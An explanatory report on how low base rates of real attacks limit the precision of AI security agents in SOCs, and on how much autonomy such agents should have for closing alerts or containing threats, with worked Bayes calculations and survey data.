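# Base rates and the case against fully autonomous response by AI security agents

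## What AI security agents do and which decisions they can take alone

An AI security agent is a program that uses a large language model to examine warnings of possible cyberattacks and, where its owner permits, to respond to them. Most work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that monitor an organisation's systems for attacks and respond to them. Companies, governments and operators of critical infrastructure run their own centres or hire one as a service. In some centres, an agent can now dismiss a warning as harmless, disconnect a computer from the network or lock an employee out of an account within seconds, before anyone has looked at the case. Whoever runs the centre has to decide which of these steps the agent may take alone.

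### One alert from detection to containment

Suppose an employee logs in from Berlin at 9 a.m., and the same account logs in from Singapore forty minutes later. Security staff call this pattern an "impossible traveller", because no one travels that fast. The logins match a rule in the company's detection software, which sends the SOC an alert, a notice that some activity may be an attack. The alert contains little more than the account name, the two places and the times. Other alerts come from endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors individual laptops and servers, and from a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which gathers logs from the whole organisation and picks out suspicious combinations of events.

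The SOC then has to triage the alert, deciding whether to close it, investigate it further or act on it. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour. Tier 1 analysts review alerts first, Tier 2 analysts investigate those that Tier 1 escalates, and Tier 3 analysts hunt for intruders and do forensic work. Tier 1 either closes or escalates each alert, according to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026). When an agent does this work, it escalates a case by passing it to a person and waiting for a decision.

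For the Singapore login, an analyst would check whether the login came from a familiar device, what the account did next, and whether the employee uses a virtual private network (VPN), which can make traffic appear to come from another country. If the employee had merely turned on the VPN, the alert was a benign trigger, meaning the rule correctly detected two distant logins but the activity behind them was legitimate. Real attacks are rare among alerts. Ndichu and colleagues cite one large SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to one.

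Suppose that ten minutes after the second login, the EDR software reports an unknown program on the employee's laptop. The two alerts could mean that an attacker stole the password and then installed malicious software. The SOC may choose containment, which is meant to stop an attack from spreading. It could lock the account, end its open sessions and isolate the laptop by cutting its network connections. But the same alerts would appear if the employee had switched on the private network and the IT department had installed new software that morning. In that case, containment would make the employee lose a few hours of work. If the unknown program were on the server that processes the company's orders, the same mistake would do much more harm.

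### How response became automatic

Automatic response is much older than language models. In the *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), written for the US standards agency NIST, Karen Scarfone and Peter Mell distinguished intrusion detection systems, which record and report suspicious events, from intrusion prevention systems, which also try to stop them. A prevention system could end a network connection or user session, block an account or internet address, reconfigure a firewall, or strip an infected attachment from an email. Scarfone and Mell warned that no such system detects attacks with complete accuracy, and that reducing false alarms usually means missing more attacks, and vice versa. Administrators could therefore decide whether to allow automatic response, as organisations now must with agents. They could usually turn prevention off separately for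 each type of alert, as Radack (2007) noted in *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems*, NIST's summary of the guide.

Scripted responses came next, run by platforms for security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR). *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) describes how these platforms connect a SOC's separate tools and run playbooks across them. A playbook is a fixed workflow with conditions. A playbook for the impossible traveller might look up both internet addresses, compare them with the company's own private network, and lock the account if neither matches. Engineers can read a playbook beforehand and know what it will do. But according to *Agentic SOC explained* by Vectra AI, which sells detection and response tools, a playbook tends to fail silently in cases its author did not foresee.

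An agent chooses its own investigative steps. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent observes the current state, selects an action such as a database query, carries it out, and reasons over the result to pick the next step. Given the Singapore login, the agent might look for a travel booking and, if it finds none, search for other accounts that logged in from the same address.

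This freedom lets an agent attempt cases that no playbook covers, but it also means that nobody can list in advance the evidence a verdict will rest on. Nie and colleagues reviewed 100 papers and concluded that researchers have built agents that can act, but not yet agents with bounded authority or auditable behaviour. An organisation therefore has to limit the agent's authority itself, through the permissions it grants. It can also combine agents with playbooks, so that the agent investigates freely but can only trigger responses that engineers have written and tested.

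### Closing an alert and containing a threat

An agent can take two quite different decisions alone. In autonomous closure it dismisses an alert as harmless and no person sees it. In autonomous containment it changes a live system without prior human approval. Each can be right or wrong, which gives four outcomes:

| | The activity is an attack | The activity is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent contains** | The attack stops early | False positive: legitimate work stops |
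| **The agent closes the alert** | False negative: the attacker carries on | Correct, and an analyst saves time |

When an agent wrongly disconnects an employee's laptop, the employee will probably ring the help desk within minutes. Nobody complains when the agent wrongly closes an alert, so the SOC may learn of that error only when the attacker does visible damage.

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations and found that delegating work to language models had shifted their main worry from false alarms to missed attacks. A majority wanted the models to err towards false positives and leave the final check to people. That is sensible if an agent can only close or escalate alerts, because an extra false positive just takes some of an analyst's time. If the agent can also contain threats, its false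 positives will lock accounts and disconnect servers. One manager had used a model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups as data theft because large encrypted transfers at night fit the pattern, and it could have stopped the backups if it had been allowed to block traffic.

The interviewees disagreed about containment. One analyst thought automated actions were too risky. Another thought delay was more dangerous and said that an accidentally locked account was "not a big deal", because an administrator could unlock it the next day. The manager with the backups worried about an agent isolating a critical server or blocking a business partner's domain. These views conflict less than they seem to, because locking an account is very different from isolating a server.

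Escalation avoids both errors for the moment, but it takes time and uses up analysts' attention, which declines as they review many harmless alerts. Kohgadai (2026), in *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, reports that an alert waits 55 minutes on average before an analyst picks it up, and that a thorough investigation then takes about 75 minutes. He compares these times with an estimate by the security company CrowdStrike that criminal intruders need 29 minutes on average to move beyond the first machine they enter. Kohgadai works for Prophet Security, which sells AI agents to SOCs, and the two sets of figures come from different organisations. Still, if the order of magnitude is right, an agent that waits in the ordinary queue for approval will often receive that approval too late.

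### Before, after or never: where the person stands

Practitioners distinguish three arrangements for human control. With a human *in* the loop, the agent proposes an action and a person approves it first. In the example, an analyst would approve or refuse a request to isolate the laptop. With a human *on* the loop, the agent acts and a person can intervene afterwards, so the analyst would find the laptop already isolated and reconnect it if the agent had erred. With the human *out of* the loop, nobody takes part in the individual case, although someone may audit the agent's record later. The analyst would learn of the isolation only when the employee complained.

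The same arrangements apply to closing alerts. A person can confirm every closure, look through a list of closed alerts and reopen the doubtful ones, or never see the closed alerts at all. The second option gives little protection unless somebody reads the list.

Mohsin and colleagues divide the range more finely, into five levels that they adapted from a standard for self-driving cars:

- Level 0: analysts do everything by hand.
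- Level 1: the AI ranks alerts and recommends steps.
- Level 2: the AI prepares a response and waits for approval of critical actions.
- Level 3: the AI carries out defined tasks alone, such as isolating infected computers, and involves analysts in exceptional cases.
- Level 4: the AI runs most of the operation, while people set policy and audit.

The most important boundary for containment is between Levels 2 and 3, but the labels make it unclear. Mohsin and colleagues call Level 3 "Human-in-the-Loop", yet they describe analysts who supervise after the system has acted. A buyer who hears that a product keeps a human in the loop should ask whether that person approves taking a computer offline beforehand or reviews it afterwards.

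They also offer a formula for how much autonomy a task should have: A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T). Here C is the task's complexity, R its risk and T the analysts' trust in the system, each between 0 and 1, and the two λ values are weights. Trust depends on how explainable the system is, how it has performed and how uncertain it is. The formula raises autonomy with trust and lowers it with risk, but it is a poor rule for granting permissions because high trust nearly cancels risk. With both weights at one half and trust at 0.9, a task of the greatest possible complexity and risk still scores 0.9, which falls in the band for Level 4. The formula also has no separate term for how rare attacks are or for whether anyone can undo the action.

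### How far autonomy has gone in 2026

Most organisations that use AI in their SOCs still keep a person in the loop, according to 2026 surveys. Security tool vendors paid for nearly all of these surveys, which measure what staff report about their workplaces. Those reports can differ from what the tools do.

Kohgadai's figures come from a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners that the research firm ViB ran for Prophet Security. Forty percent run AI in their SOC, so the results on autonomy come from about 100 teams. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. Among these teams, 57% require a person to review every verdict before closure. As for action, 13% limit the AI to read-only triage, and 44% let it recommend steps that a person then carries out. Another 30% let it take low-risk actions automatically, and 13% also allow medium-risk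 actions, but no respondent grants it full unsupervised autonomy.

Vectra AI cites the same survey for the claim that only 30% of teams let AI carry out even low-risk actions automatically. But the survey's four answers add up to 100%, so that 30% is only part of the share that lets AI act, which is 43% in total. The share that does not review every verdict also happens to be 43%, and in those teams some alerts presumably close without anyone looking at them. Autonomous closure may therefore be about as common as autonomous containment.

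Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports a lower figure, with 14% of respondents allowing AI to act independently. Another 70% allow it to act with human approval, and 13% allow it only to make recommendations. The survey had more than 1,500 respondents, according to a notice on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Darktrace sells AI that can respond to attacks by itself. The figures differ partly because Kohgadai counted only teams that already use AI and asked about low-risk actions separately. Respondents' roles may also contribute, since 18% of chief information security officers in Darktrace's survey reported high autonomy, against 9% of threat analysts, who work closer to the tools.

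The training organisation SANS surveyed 536 people, all from organisations that use AI or plan to (Bromiley, 2026, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*). It found that 63% of practitioners saw significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% a year earlier. Active use rose from 50% to 78% over the same year, so more people had the chance to see the tools fail, and the increase need not mean that the tools got worse. Only 7% called their deployment fully autonomous.

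In Bromiley's survey, 37% of respondents had confidence in AI handling incident response without human involvement, but only 30% had confidence in AI confirming that a threat is real, which sound containment depends on. Only 17% of organisations formally track the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that the AI flags as attacks. SANS (2026) lists 14 sponsors of the survey, among them Microsoft, Google, Swimlane and Arctic Wolf, which sell AI tools or services for SOCs, and Bromiley works at Prophet Security, although Vectra AI describes the survey as independent. Reports of widespread failure, however, run against the sponsors' commercial interest.

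Broad use of AI does not imply much autonomy. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026), a vendor's summary of a different SANS survey, reports that 79% of SOCs use AI tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. That survey covered 444 practitioners and 69 senior executives (SANS, 2026). Vectra AI reports that the research firm Gartner put the market penetration of AI agents for SOCs at 1% to 5% in June 2026. Gartner counts agents separately from assistants that only support a person, which may explain much of the gap between its figure and Kohgadai's 40%.

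Vendors justify autonomy mainly by the number of alerts, but their surveys disagree widely on that number. Vectra AI (2026) surveyed 1,450 security staff and published the results in February. According to Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise*, the survey found 2,992 alerts a day, down from 3,832 a year earlier. Teams leave 63% of the current alerts unaddressed, and AI does 17% of the work on average. The Ponemon Institute surveyed 649 practitioners for Crogl, another seller of AI agents, and found 4,330 alerts a day, of which teams investigate 37%, as CIO Dive reported. Kohgadai found a mean close to 1,000, a median of about 100, and 28% uninvestigated. Because these figures vary so much, an organisation should count its own alerts before it accepts an argument based on volume.

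All three surveys nevertheless describe teams that leave many alerts unexamined, and 60% of Kohgadai's respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved to matter. If an agent did not close those unexamined alerts, nobody would look at them. A chief information security officer at a company with more than 150,000 employees told Thurner and colleagues that automation was essential at such volumes. His SOC already uses a language model to triage impossible-traveller alerts. Most of the other interviewees, whom academic researchers recruited without a vendor's involvement, preferred a model that assists to one that decides.

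In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*, Bromiley advises learning where a tool fails and checking its output in proportion to how much harm an error would do. A permission for "low-risk actions" follows only part of that advice, because it leaves open how sure the agent must be. Whoever writes the permissions has to specify both which actions the agent may take without asking and how certain it must be before taking them.

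## Working out how likely an alarm is to be real

How sure an agent can be that an attack is real depends on its skill and on the base rate, which is the share of real attacks among the cases it judges. When the base rate is very low, even an agent that seldom errs can be wrong most of the times it acts, because a few attacks can produce only a few correct alarms, while any of thousands of harmless cases can produce a false one. Judging an alarm without considering how rare attacks are is called the base-rate fallacy.

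### Bayes' theorem for alarms

An alarm here is any verdict that a case is an attack, whether it comes from a detection rule or from an agent. Three quantities determine how far to trust one:

- *b*, the base rate
- *d*, the detection rate, which is the share of real attacks that raise an alarm
- *f*, the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm

Suppose a SOC monitors N cases. Of these, N × b are attacks, and N × b × d of them raise an alarm. The other N × (1 − b) cases are harmless, but N × (1 − b) × f of them raise an alarm too. Precision is the share of all alarms that are real attacks. To find it, divide the correct alarms by all the alarms. N cancels, which leaves Bayes' theorem:

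precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

A tester can measure d and f on cases where the truth is already known. Someone who receives an alarm doesn't yet know the truth, so they need the precision, which is the probability that an alarm is real.

A test's accuracy can differ greatly from the chance that a positive result is correct. For example, a medical test might give the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, when the disease affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 have the disease and 99 of them test positive. But 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy people also test positive, so someone with a positive result has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

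### Axelsson's calculation

This medical example comes from Stefan Axelsson's 1999 paper *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, which applies the same reasoning to computer security. Axelsson recalled that researchers in 1988 wanted detection systems to become trustworthy enough to respond to intrusions unsupervised. They knew that much work remained, and Axelsson thought this was still true eleven years later.

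Axelsson imagined a small installation with a few dozen computers and about two dozen users. Its machines write 1,000,000 audit records a day, each logging an action. Two intrusions occur each day, and each leaves traces in ten records. Twenty records in a million therefore belong to an intrusion, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Axelsson assumed most of these figures, but he took the ten records per intrusion from an earlier study of the traces intruders leave in system logs.

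The first three rows below are his results, and the last adds a case with a lower false positive rate:

| Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66.7% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58.3% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2.0% |
| 70% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 93.3% |

Even if a detector misses nothing, a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 makes 98% of its alarms false, because there are 49,999 harmless records for every record that belongs to an intrusion. Reducing the false positive rate helps more than improving detection, since it affects this much larger group of records. Cutting it to a tenth removes nine out of ten false alarms, whereas raising the detection rate from 70% to its maximum of 100% increases the number of correct alarms by less than half.

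In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, McHugh (2000) turned this into the rule of thumb that false alarms outnumber correct ones whenever attacks are rarer than the false positive rate, even if the detector catches every attack.

Gu, Fogla and colleagues reached a similar result using a different measure in *An Information-Theoretic Measure of Intrusion Detection Capability*. They measured how much a detector's output reduces the uncertainty about whether an event is an attack. If one event in 100,000 is an attack and the false positive and miss rates are both 10%, the output reduces the uncertainty by 14%. Cutting the miss rate to 1% raises this reduction to 18%, while cutting the false positive rate to 1% instead raises it to 31%.

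In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson later compared his requirement with published tests of detectors. Several detectors had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, though a few of the best came close to meeting it. He did not conclude that good detection was impossible, and wrote that proving it impossible would take as much work as proving the opposite.

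### An agent as a second test

Axelsson's detector reads raw records, whereas an AI agent usually starts from another tool's alerts. The benchmark in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, for example, gives each agent one alert from a detector and lets it search a working SIEM for evidence. Such an agent is a second test, and its base rate is the share of alerts that come from real attacks. That share is normally much higher than the share among raw records, because the first tool has already discarded most of the harmless activity.

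Take a SOC that receives 3,000 alerts a day, three of which are real attacks. The base rate is 0.1%, ten times the figure that Ndichu and colleagues cite for one large SOC, so the example is fairly kind to the agent. Suppose the agent has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. On an average day it produces these verdicts:

| | 3 real attacks | 2,997 harmless alerts | Share of verdicts that are right |
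|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent flags as attack** | 2.85 | 149.85 | 1.9% |
| **Agent closes as harmless** | 0.15 | 2,847.15 | 99.995% |

If the agent isolated a different computer for every flagged alert, it would needlessly disconnect about 150 computers a day to stop fewer than three attacks. Improving the detection rate to 100% would raise precision only from 1.9% to 2.0%. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.1% would leave about three false alarms a day and raise precision to 49%.

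The vendor of this agent could truthfully call it 95% accurate, since it correctly judges 95% of real attacks and 95% of harmless alerts, but it is wrong in 98% of the cases where it acts. Accuracy is an average over all verdicts, and nearly all of them concern harmless alerts, so a program that closed every alert unread would be 99.9% accurate. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, considers accuracy useless in this field because it gives a harmless case that the detector correctly ignored the same weight as a detected attack.

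Vendors still advertise such figures. Elastic reports that its agents' verdicts are correct 92% of the time in its own SOC, which is lower than the score from closing every alert in the example. Rapid7 (2025) advertised 99.93% accuracy for its alert triage but described that number as a "benign alert closure rate". If this is the share of harmless alerts that the system closes, the false positive rate is 0.07%, which is very good. A buyer would still need the detection rate, because a system that closed every alert would score 100% on this measure.

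Autonomous closures, by contrast, are almost always right because almost every alert is harmless, which Axelsson called the base-rate fallacy in reverse. But the agent in the example still closes alerts for 0.15 real attacks a day, or about one a week. An auditor sampling its closed alerts at random would have to read about 19,000 on average to find one missed attack.

Precision also changes when an agent moves from a test to a real SOC. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built at Amazon Web Services on 794 simulated cases. It detected 97.1% of the attacks and correctly dismissed 73.4% of the harmless cases, a rate they call a "precision proxy". Real attacks made up 60% of the test set, so precision was about 84%. With the same two rates, precision would be about 0.4% in the SOC with 3,000 alerts.

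The term "false alarm rate" is ambiguous. Erbacher found researchers using it for the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, the share of alarms that are false, and even the share of attacks that a detector misses. In the example, the first is 5% and the second is 98%. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) uses "false alert rate" only for the share of alarms that are false. Buyers should ask vendors how they calculated the rate they quote.

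### How further evidence changes the odds

Bayes' theorem is easier to use with odds, which compare the number of real attacks with the number of harmless cases. Among flagged cases this ratio is b × d to (1 − b) × f, so:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × (d / f)

The last term, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely an alarm is when there is an attack than when there is none. In the example, the odds of an attack before the agent's verdict are 3 to 2,997, or 1 to 999. The agent's likelihood ratio is 95% / 5% = 19, so its alarm raises the odds to 19 to 999, or about 1 to 53. The alarm is useful evidence, but the starting odds were so low that an attack remains unlikely.

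The same formula gives the performance that an agent with a 95% detection rate would need in this SOC:

| Desired precision | Likelihood ratio needed | Highest false positive rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 999 | 0.095% | about 3 a day |
| 90% | 8,991 | 0.011% | 1 every 3 days |
| 99% | 98,901 | 0.001% | 1 every 5 weeks |

One check is rarely enough, but likelihood ratios multiply when the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose the agent suspects that someone in Singapore has stolen an employee's password. It could check the door-badge records in Berlin to see whether the employee was at work, and look for a travel booking. If each check also has a likelihood ratio of 19, the first raises precision from 1.9% to 27% and the second raises it to 87%. However, if each check confirms 95% of real attacks and the agent acts only when the alarm and both checks agree, its detection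 rate falls from 95% to about 86%.

Independence here means that, among harmless cases, the second check is no more likely to err where the first has erred, and that the same holds among real attacks. Two tools that read the same logs fail this condition. If the company's VPN has failed to record a connection, the logs show both tools logins from Berlin and Singapore without the innocent explanation. Suppose a second agent has the same overall error rates as the first but wrongly flags half of the harmless alerts that the first wrongly flagged. Requiring both to agree then raises precision from 1.9% to only 3.5%, compared with 27% if the checks were independent.

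Littlewood and Strigini (2004) discuss this problem in engineering in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*. They warn that if two systems each fail once in 1,000 uses, we can't multiply those rates and expect both to fail together once in a million. In the models they review, two systems tend to fail together simply because they receive the same inputs. In experiments, a second system still helped, but less than it would have if the failures were independent. They recommend choosing systems with different weaknesses, so that each is strong where the other is likely to fail. Badge records are useful in the Singapore case because a missing VPN record does not affect them.

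Using another company's language model as a second judge helps less than it appears to, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies.

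A newer study, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), supports this. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Neither study used security alerts, and the rate of agreement on wrong answers in a quiz cannot be used directly in the formula above. Still, the results make it unwise to assume independence without testing it on the SOC's own alerts.

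*Diversity with Intrusion Detection Systems* (Algaith, Elia and colleagues, 2017) tested nine configurations of four detectors against SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into a web application. Requiring both detectors in a pair to raise an alarm improved the handling of harmless traffic by around 10% on average, but reduced the detection rate by around 60%. Pairs that read different kinds of data, such as network traffic and database queries, did best. The experiment contained only 222 harmless actions across three applications, far too few to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%. But it does show that requiring agreement can greatly reduce detection when the individual detectors miss many attacks.

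### What counts as one case

Critics of Axelsson's calculation objected to his choice of unit. McHugh reports that they argued that a detector can first discard network packets (the small pieces in which data travels) whose protocols cannot carry the attack in question. That leaves far fewer packets to analyze, so a higher false positive rate becomes tolerable. McHugh did not entirely reject this argument, and thought it showed why researchers had to settle the unit before quoting any rates. DARPA, the US military research agency, had set a target of 0.1% for false alarms, and McHugh wanted it to specify "0.1% of what".

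In Axelsson's installation, a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 1,000 false alarms a day if the detector classifies each record separately, 100 a day if it classifies records in groups of ten, and about one every six weeks if it classifies each user's activity once a day.

Precision can also change when records are grouped into cases. With a perfect detection rate and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 records, the detector flags 20 intrusive records and 10 harmless ones, so two-thirds of the flagged records are real. But the 20 intrusive records come from two intrusions. If the 10 false alarms come from unrelated activities, the SOC has 12 cases to investigate, of which two (17%) are real. Axelsson avoided this by treating ten records as one event and applying the false positive rate to events. He admitted that he had "somewhat skirted the issue".

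Erbacher's calculation shows how much counting false alarms per packet can inflate the problem. He considers an organisation that receives 2.5 terabytes of data a day and uses a detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of packets. The detector would raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour. At 12 alarms per analyst per hour, the organisation would need nearly 37,000 analysts on each shift. Erbacher concludes that such detectors are not viable, but notes that the problem is smaller when a detector judges whole sessions. In practice, a tool would combine many packets from the same connection into one alert.

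McHugh's solution was to treat the information a system uses for each decision as one unit. The unit is a packet for a simple program that searches individual packets, and a connection for one that follows whole connections. A containment agent investigates an alert, or a group of related alerts, and then decides whether to isolate the laptop, so the useful unit is that decision. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* similarly recommends merging alerts about the same address into one item, because analysts mainly care about the machine.

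The number of misses also depends on whether one counts alerts or attacks. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, counted them separately in a simulated company. Google's Gemini 4 wrongly closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of attacks, but every attack had raised another alert that stayed open in the analysts' queue. In three new simulations, four attacks had no alerts left in the queue.

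Changing the unit changes the rates but not how many laptops the agent wrongly isolates. The formula works with any unit, as long as the base rate, detection rate and false positive rate all use the same one.

### How the base rate can rise

A SOC can increase the base rate before an agent sees any alerts by combining weak signals from several systems. A login from a new country, an unfamiliar device and a large download may each be harmless, but together they are more suspicious. In Canale's simulation, detectors reduced about 422,500 events a day to 4,732 signals, which software then combined into 85 alerts. Of the 114 alerts he scored over a day and a half, 65 were real, a base rate of 57%. At that rate, the agent with a likelihood ratio of 19 would reach a precision of 96%.

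This is the best reply to Axelsson's pessimism, but the figure needs three corrections. First, the simulated company had only 200 employees but about 49 attacks a day. With a tenth as many attacks and the same number of false alarms, the base rate would be about 12% and the agent's precision about 72%. Second, the combining stage detected only 39 of the 73 attacks, so the other 34 never reached the agent. Third, the harmless alerts that pass such filtering look more like attacks than the ones it removes, so the agent's false positive rate would probably be higher on them.

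Correlation also needs several good sources of data. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's systems almost never found the simulated intruders without raising too many false alarms. Those records came from a single source and had no tables linking people to devices.

More attacks would raise the base rate too. Axelsson thought they would have to reach about 30% of events to change his result, and by then the organisation would have more serious problems than false alarms. He expected the base rate to fall instead, because faster computers would produce more records while attacks would not increase as quickly. Canale's results fit that prediction. When he multiplied the people and traffic by ten, one system limited to ten false alarms a day found 32% of attacks, down from 62%.

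Base rates can also differ widely between types of alert, which an average doesn't show. Suppose two of the three real attacks in the example trigger a rule that fires only ten times a day. The base rate for that rule is 20%, and about 83% of the alerts the agent flagged there would be real. Of the alerts it flagged among the other 2,990, only about 0.6% would be real. The overall precision of 1.9% describes neither group well. The base rate can also rise sharply during an incident, since an alert from a laptop is more likely to be real if analysts have just found an intruder on the server it connects to.

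Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability is the right way to express a defender's uncertainty about when and how an attack will come, even though attackers choose their actions. But attackers can lower the detection rate by learning which activity the agent classifies as harmless and imitating it. A likelihood ratio from last year's tests would then no longer apply.

### What the argument rules out

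The base-rate argument rules out acting on weak evidence when attacks are rare, whether the decision is made by an agent or a person. An analyst with the agent's error rates, judging the same alerts from the same evidence, would also be right only 1.9% of the time. Sending a case to a person improves the decision only if the person adds information, for example by calling the employee or knowing about last night's software installation. An agent that can get the same information can improve its odds too.

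Autonomous containment may therefore still be justified, but the organisation needs to estimate precision for the particular kind of alert on which the agent will act. The precision needed depends on how much harm a wrong action or a missed attack would do. A precision of 83% might be plenty for ending a login session but too low for isolating the server that processes the company's orders. In the example, an organisation could let the agent act on the rule that fires ten times a day and require stronger evidence before it acts on any of the other 2,990 alerts.

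## Measuring the base rate and the agent's error rates

An organisation can estimate the base rate, the detection rate and the false positive rate from its own alerts. Most of the work is labelling, in which people investigate a set of alerts and compare their findings with the agent's verdicts. The estimates depend on how they define an attack, which alerts they choose and how recent those alerts are.

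### What counts as an attack

The best-known figure for false alarms in SOCs, 99%, is one person's estimate. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 people in seven SOCs. A lead analyst told them, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". Practitioners' estimates varied widely. One survey respondent reckoned that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another that 50 in 200 were.

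Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that the 99% consisted mostly of benign triggers and did not measure how often the tools themselves were wrong. For example, a rule that detects outdated versions of Java fires constantly at companies that still run them. The rule works correctly, but the company already knows about the outdated software and has decided to keep using it. In a false alarm, the rule fires on something it was never meant to detect. One SOC's rule for detecting database attacks searched for the words "drop table", a command that deletes data, and fired whenever a customer sold a piece of furniture of that name.

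Failed attacks need a label of their own. Machines all over the internet constantly scan for weaknesses and guess passwords, and nearly all of these attempts come to nothing. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, therefore counted an attack as true only if the attacker got in or did damage. The labels matter for containment because they call for different responses:

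| Label | What happened | Should the SOC isolate the targeted computer? |
|---|---|---|
| True attack | The attacker got in or did damage | Usually |
| Attack attempt | The attacker tried and failed | No, but blocking the attacker's address may help |
| Benign trigger | The rule found what it looks for, and the activity was legitimate | No |
| False alarm | The rule fired on something else | No |

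An agent that flags a failed password guess as malicious is correct, but if it then isolates the targeted server, it interrupts legitimate work unnecessarily. A SOC that counts failed attempts as attacks will overestimate the precision of such an agent. Separating false alarms from benign triggers also shows engineers what to fix. They can rewrite a rule that mistakes text about furniture for a database command, but to reduce benign triggers they need to add information about the organisation, such as a list of approved scanning tools.

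### Base rates in working SOCs

Yang and colleagues obtained 115 million alerts from the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research centre in Illinois with more than 17,000 active users. The alerts came from its network monitoring tool between 2018 and 2022. For the last 578 days, the researchers sorted all 14.4 million alerts by cause:

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
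| Benign triggers | about 7.06 million | 49% |
| Attack attempts | about 3.95 million | 27% |
| Unknown | about 3.42 million | 24% |
| True attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |

They identified true attacks from the SOC's forensic reports, then looked for alerts from the same day that involved the attacker's address or the compromised machine. They identified attempts using a router that automatically blocks addresses whose behaviour matches well-established attack patterns, and removed the benign triggers that it had also blocked. To find benign triggers, they went through every category of alert with two of the SOC's analysts and accepted only cases with clear evidence.

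This is the source of the 0.01% that Ndichu and colleagues cite, and it rests on three attacks. An attacker who broke into a database server set off 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts, mostly by using the server to attack other machines. The other two attacks set off 12 alerts and one alert. If the database intruder had set off only a few alerts, the base rate would have been about one in a million, even with the same three attacks. A SOC should therefore count incidents as well as alerts. For a containment agent, the 1,101 alerts amount to one decision, whether to cut off that server. The first alert came two minutes after the intruder connected, and an analyst cut off the server almost three and a half hours later.

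The true base rate could also be higher than measured. If one in 1,000 of the unknown quarter of alerts came from an undiscovered attack, the base rate would be about four times as high. The tool also missed attacks. Over the full four years the SOC confirmed 11 attacks, but network alerts did not reveal four of them, which users or other sources reported instead. However well an agent judges the alerts it receives, it cannot catch an attack that never raises one.

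Yang and colleagues warn against applying their figures to every SOC. The centre keeps much of its network open to researchers worldwide, which attracts scanning, and the data exclude alerts from software on individual computers. An ordinary company's base rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

Intezer's *When the whole company adopts AI* (2026) reports that 94.1% of the alerts set off by a company's own use of AI are noise, 5.8% are genuine risks and 0.02% are real attacks. Intezer sells AI tools that investigate alerts, so a high noise figure helps its business. According to The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), the sample covered about 73,000 AI-related alerts out of 16.9 million, so the 0.02% is roughly 15 alerts. The 94.1% does not describe SOC alerts in general, because AI-related alerts made up only 0.43% of the total.

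The base rate can depend heavily on which alerts a SOC counts as real. Intezer's middle category covers exposures that nobody has exploited, such as a coding agent that a developer runs with its permission checks turned off. If a SOC counts these as real, its base rate for AI-related alerts is almost 6%, about 290 times the rate for attacks alone. Somebody should talk to that developer, but isolating the laptop would rarely make sense.

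AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Coding agents routinely open command shells, read stored passwords and download packages, as intruders do early in an attack. As more staff use these agents, the rules that detect such actions will set off more false alarms, and the base rate of real attacks among their alerts will fall even if the number of attacks stays the same.

### Labelling a sample of alerts

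To measure its own rates, a SOC should sample alerts at random from everything its tools produced, including those that an analyst or the agent closed and those that nobody opened. A sample of only escalated cases would omit every wrongly dismissed attack. Schonberg (2026), in *Alert fatigue is costing you*, uses Intezer's analysis of more than 25 million alerts to argue that SOCs can no longer justify setting aside low-severity alerts. Intezer would profit if SOCs agreed, but a SOC can test the claim with little work by labelling a few hundred of its own alerts.

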